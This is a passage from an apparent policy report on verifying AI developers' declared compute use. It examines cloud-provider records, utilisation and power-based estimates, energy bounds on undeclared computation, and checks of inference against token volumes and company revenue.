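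A provider may also prefer not to report a customer in which it owns shares. Amazon's economic stake in Anthropic is roughly 9%, and that stake would lose value if Anthropic were found to have broken the rules. However, the chip-hours a provider reports for its customers, its own use and idle time must add up to the total for its fleet. To hide one customer's hours, it would have to credit them to another customer, claim them as its own work or report working chips as idle. A verifier that knew the provider's fleet from a chip registry could check the first against the other customer's records, the second against the provider's own declaration and the third against the site's electricity use.

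#### Foreign providers, resellers and a developer's own chips

A developer could also rent from a provider in a country outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's success depends on several countries adopting it, and that foreign governments and customers may distrust American providers that report to Washington. Until other countries join, a verifier could use chip sales to estimate the size of foreign clouds, but not to identify their customers.

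Resellers also obscure who uses compute within a participating country. If a company rents 50,000 chips and rents them out again, the data-centre owner sees only one customer. Heim and colleagues focus on the firms that own and operate data centres, so a reseller without its own data centres might not have to keep records. One solution is to make every company that rents out compute identify its customers. Any hours a reseller couldn't match to a user would then remain unaccounted for in its balance, which would give it a strong reason to find out who its users are.

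Heim and colleagues' definition also excludes services that offer only access to a ready-made model. This exclusion mostly works for reconciling compute, since a customer who buys Claude's output through Bedrock cannot use those chips to train its own agent. But Bedrock and Azure would still have to record the chip-hours behind each developer's models so that the verifier could separate them from the capacity the developer controls.

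Provider records become less independent as developers take over more of the hardware. Anthropic has started an initiative, "Anthropic Direct", to obtain chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and install them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Heim and colleagues would treat a developer that runs its own data centres as a provider too, so that it could not avoid a provider's obligations by describing its use as internal. The developer would then be keeping records on itself. In a rented building, though, the landlord can meter the electricity, which gives the verifier an outside measurement of how hard the chips were working.

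## Operations done, estimated from utilisation and energy

A verifier with a chip registry and an electricity meter could work out how much a fleet was able to compute and how much energy it used, but not how many operations the chips performed, which is the figure to compare with the declared training and inference. Chips rarely run near their peak rate, and energy per operation varies widely. The verifier therefore has to assume a utilisation rate or infer the operations from power use, and either estimate can be wrong by more than the undeclared computation it is looking for.

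### Model operations and hardware operations

Developers call the utilisation described earlier model FLOP utilisation (MFU), because it counts only the operations a model needs. For training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula, in which tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes:

> MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

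Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, needs a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, needs about twice as many. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If 1,000 H100s train it at 500,000 tokens a second, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ model operations a second. Their combined peak for 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁷, so the MFU is 30%.

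The full formula has a further term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits this term because it made up only about 2% of the operations in pre-training, the initial training on a large dataset.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones. Repetition is common in training because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so chips can discard some and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration can be honest, since it counts the operations the model needed. If the MFU was 30%, the HFU was 45%. Energy use depends on all the operations performed, so a verifier who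 estimated them from power readings would find 50% more than the operator declared.

Both percentages, like H100e figures, depend on the number format used for the peak rate. A run that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit numbers needs a blended peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses a harmonic mean weighted by the operations in each format. For an H100 that does half its operations in each format, the blended peak is 1.32 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using the 8-bit peak for the whole run would understate the MFU by a third.

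### Typical utilisation

Utilisation figures for training differ by more than a factor of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming above 40%, and Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that about 50% was already common. Beam's developers measured 21% in steady pre-training after optimising it, and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for Nvidia's H800, which has slower memory and connections than the H100.

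Utilisation usually falls as a run spreads over more chips, because they spend more time exchanging data and waiting for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the communication overhead at 10–15% on 64 chips, and warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), adding experts requires more chips to hold the weights without a matching increase in computation per token, so communication takes a larger share of the time.

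Fewer published figures exist for inference. Scher and Thiergart distinguish prefilling, when the model processes the prompt, from decoding, when it generates the answer. Decoding depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, so more of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Denain and Wu give no number for inference but say its MFU is lower than that of training. They therefore assume a lower MFU for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. In their main text they assume 5–20%, while a simulation in the appendix uses 1% and 10% as the 10th and 90th percentiles. A run at 1% takes twenty times as many chip-hours as the same run at 20%.

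The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* seems to make the opposite point, that low utilisation is less of a problem in inference because developers can run finished models more predictably. The two accounts probably refer to different kinds of utilisation, since predictable work keeps chips busy, but a busy chip can still spend much of its time moving data. The article also reports an MFU of about 11% across xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. The figure is second-hand, but figures for a whole fleet are rare.

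Some ordinary work has a far lower MFU. In *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a model that ranks videos for users reached 1.43% while training on six chips. Such models consist mostly of large lookup tables and do little arithmetic. Companies such as Meta run ranking models at scale, so a verifier cannot treat very low utilisation alone as suspicious.

### Option A: the hours that declared work should take

Baker and colleagues set out three options for comparing declared work with a fleet's activity. Option C, which matches each workload's physical signal, belongs with the methods for telling training from inference. In option A, the verifier counts the chip-hours during which chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

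> chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

Denain and Wu use the same formula and multiply the result by an hourly price to estimate what a training run cost. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also divides by goodput to allow for time lost to interruptions. A verifier who leaves goodput out has to include that time in the MFU or accept it as documented lost time.

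For example, the cluster of 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a month. The developer declares a training run of 2.5 × 10²³ model operations, and the verifier assumes an MFU of 30%. An H100 performs at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour, so the verifier accepts 234,000 chip-hours for the run, whatever the developer's real MFU was.

| MFU the developer achieved | Chip-hours the run took | Difference from the 234,000 accepted | Share of the cluster |
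|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 176,000 | 59,000 too many accepted | 8% |
| 28% | 251,000 | 17,000 unexplained | 2% |
| 21% | 334,000 | 100,000 unexplained | 14% |
| 18% | 390,000 | 156,000 unexplained | 22% |
| 11% | 638,000 | 404,000 unexplained | 56% |

If the assumed MFU is too high, honest but inefficient developers appear to have undeclared work. Beam's developers achieved an MFU of 21% after optimising their training, and here that figure adds 14% of the cluster to the remainder. If the assumed MFU is too low, the verifier accepts more hours than the run needed, and undeclared work that used the extra hours would not show up in the balance.

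Baker and colleagues would assume a high model FLOP utilisation (MFU), so that a developer cannot free up chip-hours for undeclared work by being more efficient than the verifier assumed. To limit false alarms, they suggest using the MFU that developers have achieved on similar work and similar clusters, or modelling the best achievable MFU. The verifier could also help developers reach the assumed level and compensate them for doing so. But the achievable MFU changes with chips and model designs. If a verifier assumed 50%, which Baker and colleagues called common, it would accept only 36% of the chip-hours in a run that averaged 18%.

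Developers can measure utilisation accurately. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* compared a fleet-wide measure with the MFU reported by the training software over 711 hours on 6,144 chips, about 4.4 million chip-hours. The two agreed within one percentage point on average. A verifier with such accurate figures would not need to assume an MFU, but the developer controls the systems that produce them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that trusting readings from a chip's own counters would require tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software that do not yet exist.

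An error in the assumed MFU can also affect the estimates for all of a developer's work. In their simulation, Denain and Wu draw a single MFU and apply it to every model, because they think utilisation depends largely on the market or the period. If they are right, the error does not cancel out over more training runs.

### Option B: operations inferred from power

In option B, the verifier starts from the energy the chips used and estimates how many operations they performed:

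> hardware operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The integral adds up the operations over the period, since both power and efficiency can change from one moment to the next. The verifier then works out how many of these operations the declaration explains:

> operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The ratio HFU ÷ MFU is the allowance for repeated operations. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the true ratio is 1.5. A verifier who set the ratio to 1 would account for only 10²⁵ of the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so an honest developer would appear to have done 5 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations. If the verifier allowed 1.5 but the developer had repeated nothing, the developer could hide 5 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations within the allowance.

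One remedy, according to Baker and colleagues, is to make developers keep to an agreed ratio. A ratio of 1 would be the simplest to check, but it would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally repeats no operations, so option B suits it better. For training, the strictest forms of options A and B contradict each other, because option A assumes the most efficient run possible, which usually repeats some operations, while option B assumes no repetition.

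The other uncertain quantity is the number of operations per joule. A chip uses energy for arithmetic, for moving data to and from memory, and for leakage, which continues whatever the chip is doing. Raising the clock speed increases the operation rate proportionally but increases power more than proportionally. Temperature also has an effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that training throughput for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A developer may also deliberately run its chips less efficiently to give customers quick answers. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could model the relationship between energy and operations with small errors if it knew what kind of work the chips were doing, though they had not tested this.

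Where the verifier measures power also affects the error. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but the verifier must then subtract the energy used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Metering each AI chip avoids the subtraction, but may require changing the design of thousands of servers.

### What an electricity bill adds

The verifier can calculate a site's average load from the energy on its monthly bill. At 1,454 watts of IT power per H100 and a PUE of 1.4, the example cluster would draw about 2.04 MW at full load, or 1,466 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 30 days. A bill for 1,100 MWh would mean the cluster averaged 75% of full load.

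The energy bill does not determine how many chips were working. If idle equipment draws a quarter of its full power, the same bill could come from two-thirds of the 1,000 chips running at full power while the rest stood idle, or from all of them running at three-quarters power. The two cases differ by 240,000 chip-hours, a third of the cluster's capacity for the month. The bill is more useful for testing a claim about idle time. If the developer said half its chips had been idle all month, the average load could not have exceeded about 63%, and a bill showing 75% would contradict the claim. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power supply to each server, which would also show when each one was active.

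Utility bills are available more often than direct measurements. *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (Daily Memphian, 2025) used a year of xAI's Memphis utility bills to show that water use at the Colossus data centre peaked at about 381,000 gallons a day in August 2025, well below the projection of more than 1 million. Projected capacity can therefore be a poor guide to use. Utility bills also leave out power that a site generates itself, and xAI has used gas turbines in Memphis, so a verifier would also need the turbines' fuel or output records.

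Even an accurate load figure is a poor measure of useful arithmetic, because chips still draw power while they wait for data from memory or other chips, or repeat earlier calculations. If xAI's fleet had an MFU of 11%, a verifier who applied option A with an assumed MFU of 30% would have left 63% of the chip-hours unexplained. High electricity bills would then have seemed to confirm that the chips were doing undeclared work.

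### How much computation a power reading leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared computation a chip could do without using more energy than its declared work alone might have needed. They call this amount β and express it as a fraction of the chip's capacity. They assume that the verifier can trust the meter and has already confirmed, by some other method, that the declared work took place. They count hardware operations.

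The total energy over a period is the sum of three parts:

> E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀

C_d is the number of declared operations and C_u the number of undeclared ones. r_d and r_u are the average energy per declared and undeclared operation, and E₀ is the overhead, such as the energy the chip uses when idle. The verifier can measure only the total energy, E. It knows C_d from the declaration and the other quantities only within a range.

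The most that the declared work could honestly have used is the highest r_d times C_d, plus the highest overhead. It might have used as little as the lowest r_d times C_d, plus the lowest overhead. The verifier cannot tell where between these limits the truth lies, so it cannot exclude that the difference went into undeclared work:

> C_u ≤ (range of r_d × C_d + range of E₀) ÷ lowest r_u

Undeclared work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Dividing both limits by the chip's capacity gives the bound:

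> β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared operations ÷ the most the chip could do in the period, in the declared number format | Between 0 and 1 |
| s | Range of energy per declared operation ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation | (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 |
| b | Range of overhead power ÷ (lowest energy per undeclared operation × peak rate) | 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion a second) = 0.26 |
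| γ | Peak rate in the undeclared work's number format ÷ peak rate in the declared format | 624 ÷ 312 = 2 |

Energies are in picojoules (pJ), trillionths of a joule. The energy limit, s·h + b, rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about the energy it took. The time limit, (1 − h)·γ, falls because more declared work leaves less time for other work. At h = 0.2 the energy limit is smaller, so β is 0.69. At h = 0.8 the time limit is smaller, so β is 0.4. When the declared work fills the chip's capacity, β is zero.

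The worst case is where the two limits are equal:

> highest β = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ) = 2 × 2.40 ÷ 4.14 = 1.16, at h = 0.42

A value above 1 is possible because the capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, while the undeclared work could use 8-bit operations, which the A100 performs twice as fast. A verifier with only a power reading and a confirmed number format therefore could not rule out more undeclared operations than the chip could have done in the declared format.

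Ordinary training is close to this worst case. A chip that trains all month at an MFU of 30%, with the repetition in Scher and Thiergart's example, has an h of 0.45. The formula counts the other 55% of capacity as free. This probably overstates the room for other work, because a chip waiting for data in the middle of a training step may not be able to switch to another task.

#### The measurements

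Kimpson and colleagues took these values from experiments on A100s, using the energy counter built into the chip:

- **Energy per declared operation.** They ran matrix multiplications, the main operation in neural networks, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The energy ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation. Number format made the largest difference, a factor of 13.5, followed by data values at 1.88 and data location at 1.04. For 16-bit operations alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.
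- **Overhead.** They measured the chip in five idle states. It drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending partly on how recently it had done heavy work. A 5% allowance for meter error widened the range to 41.2 watts.
- **Energy per additional operation.** They added increasing amounts of computation to a fixed job in a 10-second window and measured how much the energy rose. It took 0.53 pJ for each additional 8-bit operation and 0.77 pJ for each 16-bit one. They used slightly lower values, 0.51 and 0.76, to allow for statistical error.

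The 16-bit range also shows the difficulty with option B. If a verifier assumed 1.10 pJ per operation but the developer's chips used 2.19 pJ, the verifier would estimate about twice as many operations as the chips had performed.

The figure of 1.16 combines the least favourable value of every quantity, and one chip may never be able to reach all of them at once. To test how much of the bound a chip could reach, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used nearly the same energy, one doing only the declared work and the other adding undeclared computation. The second run stayed below the alarm level, set at three standard deviations above the honest average, while doing undeclared work worth up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. At the same h of 0.216, the formula gives 0.72. The true worst case for a verifier with this information therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

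Other assumptions lower the upper bound of 1.16 but leave it large. It would fall to 0.66 if the verifier knew that any undeclared work used 16-bit numbers, as large-scale training probably would, or to 0.91 if the verifier used the rates the test programs achieved instead of the published peak rates.

#### What extra information is worth

The bound falls to 0.059 when the verifier has everything in the table below. Each row adds to the rows above it.

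| What the verifier knows or assumes | Type | Highest β |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reading and confirmed number format | Information | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and data location | Information that no verifier can yet obtain | Not estimated |
| Energy the declared work takes, from re-running it on trusted chips | Information | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work takes at least as much energy per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | Assumption | 0.071 |
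| The chip had a program and data loaded throughout | Assumption | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work lowers the bound the most, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed the developer's chips ran at, because energy per operation changes with clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. They describe three ways to learn it, none of them ready for use: a signed report from the chip, a rule that facilities must lock their clocks, or an antenna that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

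The bound of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips and the developer's differ by only 0.05 pJ per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which supports this assumption for chips of the same model. With a gap of 0.2 pJ, which Kimpson and colleagues use to represent chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

The final two reductions rest on assumptions about the undeclared work and the state of the chip rather than new evidence. The two pieces of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues tested came from Pythia-6.9B running on real text, and they took at least 2.53 pJ per operation. The figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. Useful work presumably takes more energy than that, but two examples cannot show how much more every useful program would need.

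Even a β of 0.059 can represent many chip-hours, because β is a share of peak capacity and most work runs far below the peak. Suppose the A100 figures held for a whole fleet, and declared work filled 85% of the chip-hours at 30% of the peak rate. Then h would be 0.255 and, with every row of the table in place, β would be 0.045. Work of that size, also running at 30% of the peak rate, would fill the remaining 15% of the fleet's chip-hours. The verifier could not tell from the energy total whether those hours had been idle.

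Monitoring for longer would not tighten the bound, because the uncertainty about energy per operation is systematic. Longer monitoring averages out only random meter noise, which Kimpson and colleagues already leave out of their calculation. The bound uses only total energy, but a verifier could learn more from how power changes from moment to moment, since real chips cannot change their power draw arbitrarily.

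#### What one chip leaves untested

All the values come from one model of chip, the A100, in one cluster. Newer chips have different energy costs and support more number formats. The formula would still apply, but a verifier would have to measure s, b and γ again for each type of chip in a fleet.

Kimpson and colleagues could not set the chip's clock speed because of the cluster's settings, so it stayed within about 3% of one speed during the main measurements. They estimate that changing the voltage, which varies with clock speed, could alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. A developer that controls its own clocks could also use this range, so the true bound could be higher than 1.16.

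A data centre also contains thousands of chips that share power supplies and cooling. Each chip has its own h, and the total uncertainty depends on how the developer spreads the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole facility, which they call an open question.

An outside meter would also make the overhead less certain. The chip's internal counter records only the chip's own energy, whereas a meter on the power feed also records conversion losses and cooling. Uncertainty about overhead already accounts for about 70% of the 0.059 bound. A trusted on-site sensor that measured the overhead directly would lower the bound to about 0.03, but an ordinary meter on the feed would probably raise it above 0.059.

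## Declared inference checked against tokens, prices and revenue

An electricity meter leaves a wide range of possible work open, but for inference a verifier has another kind of evidence, because developers sell the output. They measure it in tokens, which can be pieces of code or images as well as text. Many customers pay for each token, while individual users can pay a fixed monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A verifier can therefore estimate inference compute from the volume of tokens or from the money that customers paid:

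> chip-hours = tokens served ÷ tokens per chip-hour
>
> chip-hours = revenue × (1 − gross margin) ÷ price per chip-hour

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI developer is mostly inference compute. Inference can therefore be estimated from a developer's accounts as well as from its usage logs, so a developer that overstated its inference would have to make both sets of records match the false figure.

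### From revenue to chip-hours

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate what Anthropic spent on inference in 2025. Revenue was about $4.5 billion and the gross margin about 40%, which leaves about $2.7 billion for inference. The number of chip-hours this bought depends on the price per chip-hour.

| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 1.8 billion | 205,000 |
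| $3.00 | 0.9 billion | 103,000 |

Anthropic's later filings support the totals. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Epoch AI's figures of $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research and training add up to $6.8 billion. That is about 7% below the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal took from the draft prospectus, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

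The split between inference and research is less certain. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion serving customers and had revenue of $1.16 billion, a gross margin of 12%, according to Tom's Hardware. For the whole year to reach 40%, the second half would have needed a margin of about 50%, which is plausible because the margin was 85% in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's total bill also gives a rough idea of the price. Sacra puts its compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.38 billion, which leaves about $2.9 billion for the last quarter. Epoch AI's median estimate for December is 1.19 million H100e. If Anthropic had used that many throughout the quarter, it would have paid about $1.11 per H100e-hour. The fleet was probably smaller in October, which would make the true price somewhat higher, but the $1.50 row looks closer than the $3.00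 row.

A margin also goes out of date quickly. Applying a 40% margin to Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 gives a serving cost of $9.8 billion. That is about four times the $2.38 billion in the filing, and more than Anthropic's total compute bill of $8.95 billion. PitchBook (2026) made a similar error when it estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter. At that margin, serving customers would have cost about $6.5 billion of the quarter's $11.56 billion revenue, but Anthropic spent only about $5.6 billion on all compute. PitchBook worked from compute data and may have counted some training as a cost of serving customers.

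The estimate of inference cost is more sensitive to errors in the margin when the margin is high. An error of five percentage points changes the estimate by 8% at a 40% margin and by a third at an 85% margin.

Multiplying revenue by one minus the developer's own gross margin only gives back the cost of serving customers that the developer reported, because the margin is calculated from that cost. A developer that, like Anthropic, does not publish how it divides its shared compute could book a secret training run as a cost of serving customers. This would lower its reported margin, which a company about to sell shares would want to avoid, but a private or state-owned developer might not care. The estimate is an independent check only if the margin comes from other evidence, such as token counts and measured throughput.

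#### OpenAI during the GPT-5 period

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated OpenAI's inference cost for the four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. They had no cost figures for the period itself, so they worked from the year:

1. OpenAI earned about $13.1 billion in 2025 at a reported gross margin of 33%, so inference cost about $8.8 billion.
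2. It earned $6.1 billion of this in the GPT-5 period. If inference cost rose in step with revenue, the period's share was $4.1 billion.
3. Other computing costs added about $0.2 billion.

They round the result to $4 billion of inference compute against $6 billion of revenue. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, $4 billion buys 1.3 to 2.7 billion chip-hours, or 437,000 to 875,000 chips running for the whole 127 days.

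The revenue figure seems sound, because capefearadvisors reports that OpenAI's audited accounts give $13.07 billion for the year. The cost figure is more doubtful. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's inference spending on Microsoft's Azure cloud at $8.67 billion by the end of September, nearly as much as Sevilla and colleagues allow for the whole year. At the third-quarter rate ($3.65 billion for the quarter), inference in the GPT-5 period would have cost about $5 billion.

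The same documents contain a larger discrepancy for the first half of 2025. Zitron found $5.02 billion of inference spending on Azure, whereas earlier reports had put OpenAI's cost of revenue at $2.5 billion. Inference for free users probably explains most of the difference. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI booked it under sales and marketing, which came to $2 billion in that half-year. On revenue of $4.3 billion, the gross margin is 42% using the reported cost of revenue and −17% using Zitron's figure. A verifier who relied on the 42% margin would miss half of the inference spending.

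### From tokens to chip-hours

Google's data centres were processing about 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, roughly seven times as many as a year earlier, according to Network World's *Google transforms its data center architecture for agent era*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives a more recent figure for only the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which other companies' software uses Google's models. They handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or 1.38 quadrillion over 30 days.

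These volumes come without a throughput figure, so the divisor has to be calculated. Reading or generating a token takes one forward pass, about two operations per weight. Suppose that a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and that an H100 serves it at 10% of its 16-bit peak:

> tokens per chip-hour = (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 10%) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.8 million
>
> chip-hours = 1.38 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 780 million

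That is about 1.1 million H100s running all month. Google does not publish the size of its models. The 10% is a guess within Denain and Wu's range of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using illustrative ranges.

| Assumption | Range | H100s needed all month | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 20 to 200 billion | 0.2 to 2.2 million | 10 |
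| Requests served together | 32 to 8 | 0.5 to 2.0 million | 4 |
| Input reused from a cache | 70% to none | 0.4 to 1.1 million | 2.7 |
| Output as a share of all tokens | 5% to 30% | 0.5 to 1.3 million | 2.6 |

Model size matters most, because operations per token grow in proportion to the number of weights in use. A developer's cheap and expensive models may differ tenfold in operations per token, so a token total that doesn't separate them is of little use.

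Batching, or serving several requests together, lets a chip read the model's weights from memory once to generate a token for each of many users. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, enough to read 100 billion one-byte weights about 33 times a second. If each reading served one user, a chip would generate about 120,000 tokens an hour, and Google's API traffic would need 16 million H100s. The central estimate corresponds to about 15 users at a time. Larger batches make each user wait longer, so a developer that sells fast answers needs more chips for the same number of tokens.

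Caching lets a model reuse its intermediate results for text it has already processed. This saves a lot of compute when an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If 90% of tokens are input and the cache supplies 70% of those, then 63% of all tokens take almost no compute.

The mix of input and output tokens matters because chips use less of their arithmetic capacity when writing output than when reading input. In the table, assumed use is 30% of peak for reading and 3% for writing, so an output token takes ten times as long as an input token.

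If the four ranges were independent 90% intervals, the upper end of the combined interval would be about 20 times the lower end. A verifier could rule out part of that interval using the size of Google's fleet. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. At 1.8 million tokens per chip-hour, May's 3.2 quadrillion tokens would have needed 2.5 million H100e, leaving little for training, advertising and cloud customers. Google's throughput is therefore probably higher than 1.8 million. Its smaller models may be one reason. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) reports that he described strong demand for the Flash series.

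#### What counts as a token

Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. If a model writes four reasoning tokens for each visible one, a log of visible answers understates its output by a factor of five. A verifier also can't infer token counts from the results users obtained, because different models can use very different numbers of tokens to get the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025, and that GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score eight months later.

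Token totals also depend on what is counted. Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide, whereas a tracker cited in TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) gives about 370 trillion a day, or 11 quadrillion a month. TechRadar also compares Google's total with a worldwide estimate by the memory maker SanDisk. It notes that Google counts tokens "processed" and SanDisk tokens "generated", and that neither company explains exactly what it includes. A declaration would need to list each model's new input, cached input, reasoning and visible output tokens separately.

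### Inference that brings in no revenue

Revenue is a check only on paid inference. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most another $640 million, and that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, $5.93 billion would pay for about 3 billion chip-hours, or 680,000 chips running for six months, and customers could not confirm any of those hours.

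The share of inference compute that goes to free users varies greatly between developers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent 40% to 50% of its inference compute on them in 2025. For Anthropic, the upper estimate is about a fifth of the compute spent on paying and free users together. A verifier could count accounts and messages, but a developer can create free accounts and fill them with automated traffic, paying only for the compute.

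**Internal use.** Anthropic books the compute for its own use of Claude as research and development. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, the agents would need about 10,000 H100s, given the 100-billion-weight model and the 3% of peak assumed for writing. That is less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. A model ten times larger would need about 100,000. Processing the text that the agents read would add to both figures. A developer could also plausibly label undeclared work on agents as internal use, because reinforcement learning rollouts are also inference without a customer.

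**Bundled products.** Google's AI Mode, which answers questions inside its search engine, has over a billion monthly users. Advertisers pay for search as a whole, so none of the revenue can be clearly attributed to the model. Google has said that its cost per AI response is at its lowest since launch, but a verifier would need to know the actual cost and the number of responses.

Sevilla and colleagues made this kind of calculation for Sora, OpenAI's video app. They estimated that it had produced 330 million ten-second videos, which would have sold for $330 million at the API price of $0.10 a second. After subtracting an assumed profit, they put the compute cost at around $250 million. The method works for any product with a similar service on public sale, although the price may include far more profit than they assumed.

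**Models served by a partner cloud.** Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through a partner cloud as revenue, before the cloud's fee. OpenAI receives about 20% of what Microsoft earns from selling its models on Azure, according to Zitron. A customer who spends $100 would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but about $20 to OpenAI's, and inference for the Azure sales runs on Microsoft's chips. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum expected the US securities regulator to examine how these sales are classified. Before applying a margin, a verifier should remove sales for which the developer did not supply the compute.

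### Whether price can stand for cost

Published figures show that developers' markups vary too much for a verifier to estimate inference costs from price lists and sales without access to company accounts.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Inference compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $1.02bn | 88 cents |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53m | $38m | 72 cents |
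| OpenAI, GPT-5 period, free users included | $6bn | $4bn | 67 cents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27m | $9m | 33 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $2.38bn | 15 cents |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI compiled their figures. Compute per dollar of revenue varies sixfold across the table, and Anthropic has both the highest and lowest figures, one year apart.

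A fall in token prices does not show how much the compute behind each token has fallen. The average price of a million tokens fell from $17 to $2 in about two years, according to Exame. If costs had fallen as fast as prices, a verifier who still used the old price as a measure of cost would overestimate the compute behind each token more than eightfold. Costs and prices sometimes fall together. Anthropic said it had cut the cost of typical tasks by about 40% with Opus 5.5 and 25% with another model while keeping its margins, partly because the models had become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five to ten times a year. But Anthropic's margin rose from 12% to 85% in a year, so over that period its serving costs fell much faster than its revenue per unit of work.

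Scarcity may explain part of that margin, since a developer that cannot meet demand can charge more than a seller with idle chips. Subsidies reduce margins. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argued before the accounts became public that developers still partly subsidised AI use. The accounts contradict this for Anthropic's paying customers as a group, though some subscriptions may still lose money. The leaked Azure figures suggest that OpenAI's inference, including for free users, cost more than the company earned in early 2025.

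The price of a chip-hour varies too. Of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion went to more expensive short-term capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If long-term capacity cost $2 an hour and short-term capacity $4, the bill would cover 3.7 billion chip-hours, but dividing the whole bill by $2 would give nearly 5 billion.

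A verifier can use prices to check whether a declaration has the right order of magnitude. A more precise check requires the developer's costs for the same products and months.

### Records that would narrow the estimate

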